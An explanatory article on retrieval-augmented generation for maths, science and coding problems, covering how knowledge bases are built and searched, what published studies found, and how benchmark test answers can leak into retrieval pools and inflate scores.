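# Retrieval-augmented generation for reasoning tasks: building the knowledge base and keeping test answers out of it

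## What retrieval does for a reasoning model, and what counts as a leak

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model access to outside texts. A search component picks the few documents in a store that best match a question and passes them to the model with the question, so the model can draw on them in its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for questions that most people would have to look up. Developers have since applied it to mathematics, science and programming problems, where the model has to work out the answer.

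It is hard to measure whether retrieval helps on reasoning tasks. Researchers score these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and copies of many benchmarks are on the web. If the document store contains a test question with its solution, the model can copy the answer, which raises the score even if the system is no better at solving problems.

The knowledge base is everything the system may draw on: documents, solved problems, reasoning traces (the intermediate working that models wrote on earlier problems), and short lessons distilled from those traces. An entry is one retrievable unit, such as a passage or a worked solution. An item is a test question together with its reference answer. The retrieval pool for an item is the part of the knowledge base that the system may search when answering that item's question.

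### The pipeline, followed through one problem

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of retrieval for questions that need reasoning, includes this problem. Mary is baking ten cookies. Each one is a triangle, a circle or a square, and she wants the shapes to be as varied as possible. What is the smallest possible number of cookies of the most common shape? Three of each shape makes only nine cookies, so one shape needs a fourth, and the answer is 4.

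Before any question arrives, the developer cuts the texts in the pool into entries. Lewis and colleagues cut every article in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word passages, 21 million in all. For mathematics, it often makes more sense to make each entry a whole theorem or worked solution, since a cut in the middle of a proof can separate a conclusion from its assumptions. A neural network called an encoder then turns each entry into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together. The developer stores these vectors in an index.

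When Mary's problem comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever compares that vector with the stored ones (Lewis and colleagues multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products) and returns the k entries with the highest values. They used k of 5 or 10 in training. The system puts the k entries in front of the question and gives the whole text to the model. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, write the procedure in one line:

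y ∼ L(D(q; C, k) ⊕ q)

Here q is the question, C is the pool, D(q; C, k) is the k entries the retriever returns, ⊕ joins texts end to end, L is the language model, and y is the answer it generates.

Suppose one of the entries for Mary's problem states the pigeonhole principle: if n objects are sorted into m groups, at least one group holds at least n/m objects, rounded up. The model still has to match the cookies to the objects and the shapes to the groups. It then computes 10/3, rounds up to 4, and checks that a split of 4, 3 and 3 reaches that bound.

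Many current systems are more elaborate. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs that filter and re-rank the entries before the model reads them, and others that alternate between searching and reasoning, using a partial solution to decide what to search for next. Some search the live web instead of a stored pool. In all of them, text from outside enters the model's input, and the answer depends on it.

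### Why a useful text need not contain the answer

The ideal entry for a factual question, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, states the answer. For Mary's problem, it supplies a method instead, so a library could hold everything a solver needs without mentioning cookies or the number 4.

Some evidence for this difference comes from training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones and ranked five million training documents by their estimated influence on a model's answers. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of the time for a 35-billion-parameter one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere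 in the five million documents. The influential documents for these questions often demonstrated a procedure, such as code for computing the slope of a line. The problems were easy and the study examined training, not retrieval, so it is only indirect evidence about what a retriever should fetch.

In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with two kinds of knowledge: factual (definitions, formulas, theorems) and procedural (how to break up a problem, which approach to try and when to backtrack). Synthesized procedural knowledge raised reasoning models' scores more than synthesized factual knowledge did. They note that the two kinds differ in function, since a procedure may quote a theorem while explaining how to use it.

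Arabzadeh and colleagues describe a problem about sets of integers from a 2026 mathematics competition. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed to solve it in all eight attempts. When the retriever supplied short lessons on mistakes that solvers make in other set-theory problems, including a warning about faulty division into cases, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The example is hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of an average gain, but it shows what legitimate help can look like, because the lessons came from a separate collection of problems.

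Such texts are hard to find because they may share few words with the question. Su and colleagues report that one leading retriever scored 59.0 on a standard retrieval test but 18.3 on BRIGHT. Scores go up to 100 and are higher when relevant texts rank near the top. For Mary's problem, a keyword search returned an exercise about butter cookies and biscuits that needs only addition and subtraction.

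The same weakness makes leaks more dangerous. A copy of the test item matches the question almost word for word, so nearly any retriever will rank it first, ahead of the theorem. One copy in a retrieval pool of millions of entries is therefore enough to compromise the test item, whereas one copy among billions of training texts may have little effect on the model.

### What the score is meant to estimate

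The item about Mary's cookies matters mainly as a sample of similar problems, because the aim is to learn how the system would do on those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

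With retrieval, the second quantity needs one more condition. The target is accuracy on a new problem of the same kind, given a library that does not contain that problem. In the notation above, with P for the population of problems and a for the correct answer:

target = average over (q, a) drawn from P of Pr[ L(D(q; C₋q, k) ⊕ q) = a ]

C₋q is a retrieval pool that excludes the problem q and anything derived from it. A benchmark score estimates performance with such a pool only if each item, and anything derived from it, is excluded from the pool used to answer it. One way to arrange this is k-fold splitting, which divides the benchmark into parts and keeps each item's own part out of its pool.

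Let c be the share of test items that leak, A the accuracy the system would have without leaks, and B its accuracy on the leaked items. If the leaked items are otherwise typical, the measured score is (1 − c)A + cB, which exceeds A by c(B − A). If a tenth of the items leak and B is 95%, the excess is 3.5 percentage points when A is 60% and half a point when A is 90%. The same leak therefore inflates scores more for weaker systems and on harder benchmarks.

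### Three routes by which an answer can leak

Leakage is information about a test item's answer that reaches the system because it derives from the item itself. Every useful entry in the knowledge base carries some information about the answer, and a theorem that makes a problem easy is not a leak. Information spoils the test when it exists only because the item does.

Such information can be stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned during training. Training corpora contain much of the public web, including benchmark questions, solutions and discussion threads. A model trained on a benchmark item may reproduce the answer. The retriever's encoder also has weights, so training the retriever on benchmark questions can leak information in the same way.

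Test material can also be in the retrieval pool. A collection of solved problems may include test items, or a developer may have built lessons from the same questions later used to score the system.

Finally, a leak can occur through live search during the test, when the system searches the web for help and finds material derived from the benchmark. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Measured rates vary a good deal between benchmarks and systems.

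In *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) explains that a score meant to reflect reasoning over evidence instead reflects recall if the answers leaked into the model's weights, or lookup if they leaked through a retrieved page. Dammu treats everything a system retrieves at test time as one channel. Separating stored pools from the web is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can inspect a stored pool before the test and remove what should not be there, but nobody can do that to the web.

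Keeping test answers out of the retrieval pool prevents leaks only through the pool. The model may still have memorized answers during training. Running the same model on the same items without retrieval (the no-retrieval baseline) helps somewhat, since any memorized answers raise both scores, but a retrieved text might still help the model recall an answer that the question alone did not. If the system uses live search, a developer can prevent leaks from the web by replacing it with a clean stored pool, but the test then measures a different system from the one that searches the web.

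### Four texts for one item

The definition is easy to apply to some of the four possible entries for Mary's problem and harder to apply to others. The theorem and the problem about points come from Su and colleagues, and the version with 17 cookies is invented for comparison.

| Entry in the pool | What the model still has to do | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| The pigeonhole principle, stated in general | See that it applies, identify objects and groups, check that 4 is reachable | No |
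| A solved problem: of 19 points in a square cut into nine smaller squares, at least 3 lie in the same small square | Recognise the shared principle under a different surface and carry it over | No |
| A renumbered copy: Mary bakes 17 cookies in three shapes, and the answer is 6 | Put 10 where the solution has 17 | Depends on the claim |
| The item itself, with the answer 4 | Copy | Yes |

A model that gave the renumbered copy's answer of 6 would be wrong, but the copy still removes nearly all the difficulty, which lay in spotting the principle. In some cases, the copy's origin determines whether it is leakage. The 17-cookie version is leakage if someone generated it from the test item, perhaps to enlarge a training set, but not if a textbook author wrote it independently, even though the effect on the model is the same.

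At that point, whether a close variant counts as a leak depends only on the claim the test is meant to support. If a company wants to know how well a system answers exam questions when it has a bank of past papers, close variants belong in the pool, because real exams reuse templates. If a researcher wants to claim that retrieved methods carry over to unfamiliar problems, the variants have to be removed, whoever wrote them. NIST makes the general point that an evaluation measures the right thing only if its tasks capture the evaluator's intent. It defines solution contamination as a model reaching information that "improperly reveals" the solution, and what is improper depends on the purpose of the test.

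The evaluator should decide what claim the scores will support before seeing them, because otherwise they will tend to choose the more flattering interpretation. If it's still unclear whether to keep a variant of a test problem in the knowledge base, removing it is safer. Removing it may slightly understate how well the model performs with access to past papers, but keeping it can invalidate the claim that the model solves unfamiliar problems.

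The judgement is harder when a question has been reworded. Mary's problem comes from a set of textbook-style questions that Su and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite as everyday scenarios. One example in their prompt turns a question about choosing a brightness threshold for an image into one about sorting twelve stickers by rarity. The two questions share almost no words, but the answer to both is 4. If the original were in the pool and the rewritten version were the test item, a search for copied text would find nothing.

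Researchers also disagree about source documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, grade leaks during live search by severity: web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that reproduce the question or its specific context, and pages that give the question and answer together. Their middle grade includes the original article the question was written from. Han and colleagues' definition, like the one used here, would not count that article as a leak, because the question derives from the article and not the reverse. An evaluator testing medical reasoning still has good reason to exclude the article, but in a test of web research, finding it may be the whole task.

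### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on retrieval and leakage comes from nine benchmarks, which differ in what they test and how widely their answers have spread.

| Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from school to professional level |
| MMLU Pro | A harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options and more questions that need several steps |
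| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; researchers often use its hardest part, GPQA-Diamond |
| MATH | Competition problems for secondary-school students, with worked solutions; MATH500 is a 500-problem selection |
| AIME | A yearly US mathematics competition, 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems with known release dates, scored by running the model's code |
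| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions by experts in over a hundred fields |
| MedQA | Multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams |
| BrowseComp | Questions with short answers that take persistent web searching to find |

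## Choosing what the knowledge base holds

Until recently, most researchers believed that retrieval did little for reasoning, but much of the evidence came from small models. In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) tested several retrieval systems on science questions that can be answered only by combining several statements. Each question came with up to 25 statements, some necessary and some distracting. In one example, the question is what type of body Phobos is. The answer follows from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a planet, and moons orbit planets. A retriever that ranks statements by similarity to the question instead selects one about how Phobos got its name, because that statement mentions Phobos.

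Even when the researchers told the retrievers how many statements to fetch, the best one reached only 47% accuracy. It missed at least one necessary statement in nearly 85% of cases, and the language model Flan-T5 then answered 19% of the questions correctly. Flan-T5 answered only 34% correctly when no necessary statement was missing, so it was weak at reasoning too. The abstract reports that Flan-T5's performance dropped by 28.6% with five retrieved statements, but that figure compares an imperfect retriever with a perfect one, not retrieval with no retrieval. Most of the models had around 250 million parameters, and none of them searched a large library, so the study provides little evidence about what a good library could do for a stronger model.

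In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested how the library's size affects scores. They assembled 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the general web. Scores on MMLU rose steadily as the library grew. Results on MedQA were mixed, and mainly the weaker models benefited. The library was also impractical because searching it quickly took more than 12 terabytes of working memory.

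### Documents: a filtered copy of the web

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier tests had failed because they lacked a suitable library. They built CompactDS, which has 380 billion words in 639 million documents. Nearly half of the words come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept all of one small curated selection of the archive, and from a larger selection they kept only the pages that a classifier rated highly for educational value. This filtering cut the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They added mathematics pages and proofs, educational text extracted from PDFs, books, research papers, Wikipedia, code and discussion forums. They also removed paragraphs that overlapped heavily with test questions, and split everything into 1.85 billion passages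 of 256 words.

A pool of that size is hard to search. Each passage becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and at four bytes a number the vectors fill more than five terabytes. Lyu and colleagues therefore search in two stages:

1. They sort the vectors into clusters and compress each one. Compression splits the vector into 256 short pieces and replaces each piece with a reference to the most similar piece in a small codebook. A passage then takes about 250 bytes instead of 3,072, and the whole index fits in 456 gigabytes of memory. For each question, the system looks only in the nearest clusters and returns up to 1,000 candidates. This search is approximate, because compression blurs the distances.
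2. A larger encoder, whose uncompressed vectors sit on disk, scores those candidates exactly. The best 3 or 10 go to the language model.

The exact stage helps because it uses the larger encoder. Rescoring the candidates with exact vectors from the original encoder barely changed the average score (53.8 before, 53.6 after), while rescoring them with the larger encoder raised it to 55.1.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The average covers MMLU, MMLU Pro, MATH, GPQA and AGI Eval, which takes its questions from exams such as the SAT. The model received three passages from the approximate search in every row except the last.

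| Pool | MMLU Pro | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 39.8 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics pages and proofs | 44.1 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Educational text | 47.4 | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Filtered web pages | 45.1 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Books | 44.0 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| Wikipedia (2023) | 43.0 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 41.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| Code from GitHub | 40.4 | 44.7 | 48.4 |
| All sources together | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
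| All sources, exact search added, 10 passages | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.1 |

The gains in the last row, 13.3 points on MMLU Pro and 9.0 on MATH, are too large to be explained by chance. Lyu and colleagues scored 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro and 700 from MATH, so the sampling error of each score is between one and two points. Giving the same model Google search results raised the average only to 51.3.

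The results from Lyu and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a diverse pool is critical. At the same settings, the full pool beats the best single source by only 0.6 points on average. On MATH, the mathematics pages alone score higher than the full pool (52.7 against 50.3), probably because the other sources push useful mathematics out of the top three results. When the researchers removed one source at a time, losing the mathematics pages lowered the MATH score by 2.6 points, losing GitHub or the 2023 Wikipedia changed almost nothing, and losing one collection of academic papers raised the average by 0.8. A designer should make sure that each tested subject has a source that covers it well. Further sources may help a little or get in the way.

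Retrieving from a mismatched source can make a model less accurate than using no retrieval. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. It scored 36.0% without retrieval and 66.2% with keyword search over PubMed, a database of research abstracts. With the same search over StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, it scored 27.6%.

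### Larger models and the ceiling on document retrieval

The gains from CompactDS shrink as the model improves. For Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU Pro rose from 57.8 to 65.4 and MATH from 72.3 to 77.0. GPQA fell in all three subjects, from 64.2 to 62.0 in physics, 78.2 to 73.1 in biology and 50.8 to 45.4 in chemistry. These drops rule out a gain close to the one on MMLU Pro, but with 448 GPQA questions in all, they do not prove that retrieval does harm.

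Results conflict for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Lyu and colleagues found that CompactDS raised QwQ-32B's score from 58.1 to 63.1 on GPQA-Diamond (ten more questions out of 198) and from 91.0 to 93.2 on MATH500. Wu and colleagues ran the CompactDS pipeline on pairs of models, one ordinary and one trained for reasoning. The ordinary models improved modestly, while the reasoning models often improved little or scored lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may amplify the effect of an irrelevant passage, since the model has more opportunity to follow it up.

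Better passages are often in the pool, but the retriever ranks them too low. To estimate how much this costs, Lyu and colleagues took 100 retrieved passages for each question and scored each passage p by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer a to question q:

score(p) = P(a | p, q) − P(a | q)

The model received the three highest-scoring passages. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1, ten points above its best ordinary result and five points above the 70B model without retrieval.

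This procedure, which they call oracle reranking, needs the correct answer, so nobody could use it in practice. It also overstates what a better retriever could add to reasoning. For example, the answer to one MMLU Pro question about the weaknesses of hash tables is range search, and the oracle chose a passage that states that searching a range with a hash table is inefficient. Lyu and colleagues note that passages with such direct answers are the most effective. Part of the oracle's gain therefore comes from answer lookup, and part may be luck, because some of 100 passages will raise the probability of the correct answer by chance.

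### Solved problems and their working

CompactDS already contains many solved problems. One GPQA question asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in two energy states in the atmosphere of Sirius, at about 10,000 K. The exact search returned a forum thread in which a student works out a similar ratio for a star at 8,000 K and another user supplies the formula. The thread shows how to do the calculation without giving the answer to the test question.

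Arabzadeh and colleagues built a knowledge base entirely from solved problems. They had the reasoning model Gemini-2-thinking solve 59,000 problems, about 53,000 of them mathematical, and kept its reasoning traces except those that overlapped with test questions. The traces average 1,641 words and include false starts and repetition. They tried storing whole traces, traces cut into 512-token chunks, and three kinds of rewrite by a cheaper model.

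For example, one of the rewritten traces is for a problem in which someone flips n coins at once and the probability that at most one shows tails is 3/16. The task is to find n. The original trace takes 3,867 tokens.

- **Steps** (391 tokens). The entry sets (1 + n)/2ⁿ equal to 3/16, tries whole numbers, finds that 5 works, and checks that the left side keeps falling as n grows, so there is no other solution.
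- **Core idea** (526 tokens). The entry gives the solution three times, each more briefly than the last. The final version is one sentence: turn the condition into an equation and search the whole numbers.
- **Common mistakes** (630 tokens). The entry warns against assuming that only one n works and against forgetting the factor n in the probability of exactly one tail. It lists checks to make and sketches the right approach.

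Rewriting the whole corpus in all three ways cost $64.74. The system then retrieved three entries per question and told the model to use them as hints.

Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy of GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in that order. OpenWebMath is a collection of mathematical web pages. The random passages come from all the web corpora combined.

| Pool | AIME 2025–2026 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
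|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 / 78.3 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 57.9 / 45.1 | 83.8 / 70.7 / 77.3 |
| Random passages | 86.7 / 73.3 / 53.3 | 58.4 / 55.0 / 46.0 | 83.3 / 70.7 / 76.3 |
| OpenWebMath | 85.0 / 63.3 / 45.0 | 58.9 / 37.6 / 39.6 | 82.8 / 69.2 / 75.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 83.3 / 76.7 / 46.7 | 57.4 / 55.0 / 42.1 | 83.3 / 34.3 / 76.8 |
| CompactDS | 88.3 / 80.0 / 58.3 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 45.4 | 82.8 / 67.7 / 77.3 |
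| Whole traces | 86.7 / 73.3 / 73.3 | 57.9 / 58.9 / 46.5 | 80.8 / 69.2 / 76.3 |
| Traces in chunks | 91.7 / 85.0 / 80.0 | 60.9 / 58.9 / 48.0 | 84.8 / 71.7 / 79.3 |
| Rewritten as steps | 91.7 / 81.7 / 73.3 | 60.4 / 61.4 / 47.0 | 87.4 / 70.7 / 80.8 |
| Rewritten as core idea | 88.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 58.9 / 60.9 / 45.0 | 86.4 / 74.7 / 78.8 |
| Rewritten as common mistakes | 93.3 / 81.7 / 76.7 | 59.9 / 58.4 / 45.0 | 84.3 / 71.7 / 79.3 |

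Retrieving from chunked traces scored higher than using no retrieval in all nine comparisons, which no web corpus did. But more than half of the total gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME, which rose from 53.3 to 80.0. The other eight gains average about three points. AIME has only 60 problems over the two years, so GPT-5's largest improvement, from 86.7 to 93.3, is four problems.

The cap on response length may explain the Gemini result. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited each response to 16,000 tokens, and on the competition problem about sets of integers, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. If that happened often, the hints may have helped mainly by getting the model to finish within the limit. That would still be useful to someone paying for tokens, but it would be weaker evidence of better reasoning. A rerun with a higher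 cap would show whether the cap explains the result.

Retrieving web text sometimes lowered scores sharply. Stack Exchange passages cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA-Diamond from 70.7 to 34.3, and OpenWebMath cut its score on LiveCodeBench from 57.9 to 37.6. Random passages left its GPQA score unchanged, so the longer input does not explain the GPQA drop. Text that resembles the question but does not help solve it seems to be more harmful than unrelated text.

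The case for rewriting is weaker than Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest. They report that rewritten traces consistently outperform raw ones, which is true of most comparisons with whole traces. Against traces in plain chunks, however, the step-by-step version scores higher in only three of nine comparisons, the core idea in four and the common mistakes in one. Averaged over the nine, plain chunks score 73.4 and the best rewrite 73.3. Choosing the best of the three rewrites separately for each benchmark overstates how well rewriting would work on new questions.

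Rewriting does help smaller models. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested four on MATH, and all four scored higher with the step-by-step version than with plain chunks. Mathstral-7B, for example, scored 47.5 without retrieval, 45.0 with chunks and 61.1 with steps. Leaks are a bigger concern with MATH than with the 2025 and 2026 AIME. Those AIME problems appeared after the source problems had been collected, but MATH dates from 2021, so only the overlap filter keeps its problems out of the pool.

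### What in a solved problem helps

To test whether a model's working is useful to retrieve, Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced the reasoning traces in the knowledge base with the final outputs of the model that produced them. On AIME, GPT-5 scored 86.7 without retrieval, 81.7 with outputs and 91.7 with traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.3 with outputs and 80.0 with traces. On LiveCodeBench, however, Gemini scored higher with outputs (56.4) than with traces (48.0), perhaps because a finished program is itself a useful example to imitate.

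They also had three models solve the same 59,000 problems and compared the resulting pools of traces. On AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.0 with traces by Gemini-2-thinking, 68.3 with traces by QwQ-32B and 45.0 with traces by GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 53.3 without retrieval. GPT-5 fell from 83.8 to 52.0 on GPQA-Diamond with GPT-OSS-120B's traces. GPT-OSS-120B is a capable model, so an evaluator should try a sample of traces on development questions before paying for a whole corpus, instead of assuming that a strong solver writes useful traces.

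This comparison also gives some evidence about leakage. All three pools came from the same problems, so if the gains came mostly from finding test questions in the pool, the three should have helped about equally. They did not, which suggests that the form of the working matters. Leakage could still have contributed, because a better trace of a leaked problem is also more likely to reach the right answer.

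A larger pool did not consistently improve scores. Arabzadeh and colleagues built a second pool from 114,000 problems, with more programming and with traces written by QwQ-32B. On AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.0 with the step-by-step version of this pool and 73.3 with the smaller pool, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3 with the larger pool and 81.7 with the smaller one. Both the problems and the model that wrote the traces changed, so their effects cannot be separated.

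### Other tests, including newer models

Newer models have superseded GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several other studies from 2026 help show how far the findings carry over, though none covers the strongest models available at the end of that year.

Wu and colleagues tested open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with a much larger pool of 32 million entries. Each entry pairs a small question from a longer solution with a short procedure for answering it. At the start of its reasoning, the model writes a query, which the system matches against the stored questions. The model then makes separate groups of attempts, each guided by one retrieved procedure, and the system keeps the attempts with the shortest reasoning, on the theory that confident solutions are short. At the larger of the two budgets tested, accuracy rose by an average of 19.5% over no retrieval. The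 gain was 8.9% over a baseline with the same number of attempts and the same selection rule but no retrieval. Roughly half of the 19.5% gain therefore came from extra attempts, so a no-retrieval baseline should get the same computing budget as the system it is compared with.

Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, tested newer models on olympiad problems. Experts matched 35 of the problems with a related one that shares some underlying structure, such as a common lemma. Retrieval helped only when it supplied problems with such a structural match. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale improved the most, by up to 12%. With 35 test problems, that may mean only about four more solved, but the result agrees with the larger studies about what makes an entry useful. Retrievers often miss such entries even when the match is exact. In the paper's example, x² + y² = 1 is equivalent to √(a² + b²) = 1, but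 retrievers often rank x + y = 1 as the closer match.

Bora, Alatlı and colleagues (2026), in *EAR*, used school textbooks as the knowledge base for multiple-choice questions from a Turkish benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 83.0% correctly without retrieval and between 76.5% and 81.0% with it. Gemma, a smaller model, improved from 39.2% to as much as 51.0% with retrieval. The test has only 153 questions, but the pattern matches that of CompactDS on GPQA. A model that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from a general source and can score lower with it.

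Solved problems can also mislead a model when they call for a different method. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) gave models ten worked examples before each science problem. When the examples used the formula the problem needed, accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.7%, which the study attributes to models copying the procedure. When the examples came from other tasks in the same field, accuracy was between 62% and 86%, lower than with no examples. The researchers chose the examples themselves, so the study does not measure how often a retriever would select misleading ones.

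### The length and number of entries

The designs described so far differ in most of the choices that a developer has to make.

| Study | Entry | Number given to the model | Search query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Passage of 256 words | 3 or 10 | Question and answer options |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Chunk of 512 tokens, or a rewrite averaging 239 to 454 words | 3 | Test question |
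| Wu and colleagues | Small question with a procedure of about 208 tokens | 1 per attempt, from the top 3 or 10 | Small question written by the model |
| Xiong and colleagues | Snippet averaging 119 to 296 tokens, depending on the source | 32 | Question without options |
| Bora and colleagues | Chunk of 220 words, or up to 80 words on each side of a matching name or date | 3 or 8 | Question and answer options |

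Most of these entries are between about 100 and 450 words long. Much longer entries do worse, at least for traces. GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.0 on AIME with chunks of traces and 73.3 with whole traces. Within the usual range, length seems to matter less. Bora and colleagues compared 220-word chunks with shorter windows cut around names and dates that also appear in the question or its options. The windows cut the retrieved text by about 40%, and neither method was significantly more accurate. For solved problems, completeness probably matters more than exact length. A chunk from the middle of a solution may leave out the problem, while a short rewrite can include the question, the method and when the method applies.

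The best number of entries to retrieve depends on the model and the task. Arabzadeh and colleagues tried one, three and five, and found three the most consistent choice. Lyu and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at ten. Beyond that, scores on GPQA and MATH dropped sharply because the model began to return blank answers. Someone who saw only the final score could easily mistake this failure for bad retrieval. Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy on medical questions kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of snippets. Factual questions may benefit more from additional texts because any one of them might contain the missing fact. Developers should choose the number using questions outside the test set, since trying several values on the test items and reporting the best one inflates the score.

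### Whether entries keep their final answers

Arabzadeh and colleagues instruct their rewriting model to end every entry with the final answer to the source problem, even in the common-mistakes version, where they also tell it not to reproduce the full solution. Wu and colleagues give their rewriting model the problem and the working, and tell it to describe the general procedure and leave out particular calculations.

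A stored answer is of little use for an unrelated problem. Knowing that another problem's answer was 5 does not help a solver count how many cookies share a shape. But if a copy or close variant of a test item gets past the filters, the answer line is the part a model can copy without any work. Removing that line loses almost nothing useful and limits the damage from undetected leaks.

Removing the last line of an entry often leaves the answer elsewhere in the text. In the step-by-step entry for the coin problem, the third step shows that 5 works, so the developer would also have to replace the numbers in the working or keep only a description of the method. The common-mistakes version is the easiest to clean, because the coin entry states the result only in its answer line. None of these studies compares the same entries with and without their answers, so the effect of removing them on accuracy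 is unknown. An evaluator can measure it by running both versions on the same questions. If the score drops without the answers, some of the gain came from them, and the evaluator should examine the items whose results changed.

### Whether answer options go into the search query

A multiple-choice test lists the correct answer among the options, so a developer has to decide whether the retriever sees the options or only the question. Xiong and colleagues argue for question-only retrieval, in which the search uses the question alone and the language model sees the options afterwards. They consider this more realistic, because a doctor does not start with four candidate diagnoses, one of which is certain to be right. They adopted this rule for MIRAGE, their benchmark of 7,663 medical questions, and noted that earlier medical studies had included the options in the search.

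When the query includes the answer options, the retriever searches for texts that connect the question to each option. The model can then choose the option with the most support in those texts. This takes less reasoning than working out the answer, and it may work even when the model does not understand the question. The gain from retrieval will also not carry over to users who ask open questions.

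Some questions make no sense without their options. The MMLU Pro question about hash tables consists only of the statement that they help with all of the problems below except one. A search on that sentence would return general descriptions of hash tables. Lyu and colleagues included the options in their search, and the results contained a passage about searching in a range. For such questions, the model could write its own query after reading the question and options, as Wu and colleagues do, but it may copy the options into the query. It is simpler to search with the question alone in every case and report results separately for questions that depend on their options.

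Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4, a strong model, under the question-only rule. On the three sets of exam questions, its accuracy was slightly lower with retrieval, for instance falling from 84.0% to 82.8% on MedQA. On the two sets built from research literature, it rose from 39.6% to 70.6% on PubMedQA and from 84.3% to 92.6% on the other. PubMed contains papers closely related to the questions in these two sets, so retrieval gave GPT-4 facts that it lacked. Xiong and colleagues observe that helpful snippets can be hard to find for exam questions. The average over all five sets rose from 73.4% to 80.0%, which doesn't show that accuracy fell on the exam questions.

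### Exercises in textbooks

Textbooks are an attractive source, and educational text was among the best single sources for CompactDS. But they contain exercises, review questions and answer keys. Exam writers draw on the same material, so a textbook may include a test question or a close variant of one.

Before building their index from four textbooks for grades 9 to 12, Bora and colleagues removed 4,429 blocks of exercises and questions and kept 3,955 blocks of narrative text. The removed blocks were more than half of the total, and 336 of the 1,108 pages had no narrative text left. A developer who indexes textbooks without checking their contents may build a knowledge base that is mostly exercises and questions.

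A reasonable policy is to drop answer keys and unsolved exercises, keep worked examples as separate entries, and check those examples against the test items more carefully than the surrounding prose. A bare answer key shows no method, so it can help a model only by giving away answers or by accident. Unsolved exercises take up places among the retrieved entries without explaining anything. For the Sirius question, for example, the approximate search returned an exercise about the star's small companion, with no solution. Worked examples are worth keeping because Arabzadeh and colleagues found them useful.

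Even with exercises removed, a test can still measure lookup rather than reasoning. Bora and colleagues began with 672 questions and kept the 153 whose correct option appeared in the textbooks close to a sufficient number of words from the question. This ensured that the textbooks were relevant to the test, but it also selected questions whose answers a system could look up. Scores on these questions measure how well a system uses a source that contains the answer, and they probably overstate the benefit of retrieval for questions that the textbooks do not cover directly.

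### The benchmark's own solved items

All of this makes the benchmark itself a tempting source. Its items match the test in subject, difficulty and format, whereas a mismatched source can lower scores. They come with reference answers, and often full solutions, so developers can discard traces that reach the wrong result. Using them also saves developers from having to find structurally related problems elsewhere, which Wen and colleagues needed experts to do. Some developers also distil short lessons from a system's attempts at benchmark tasks.

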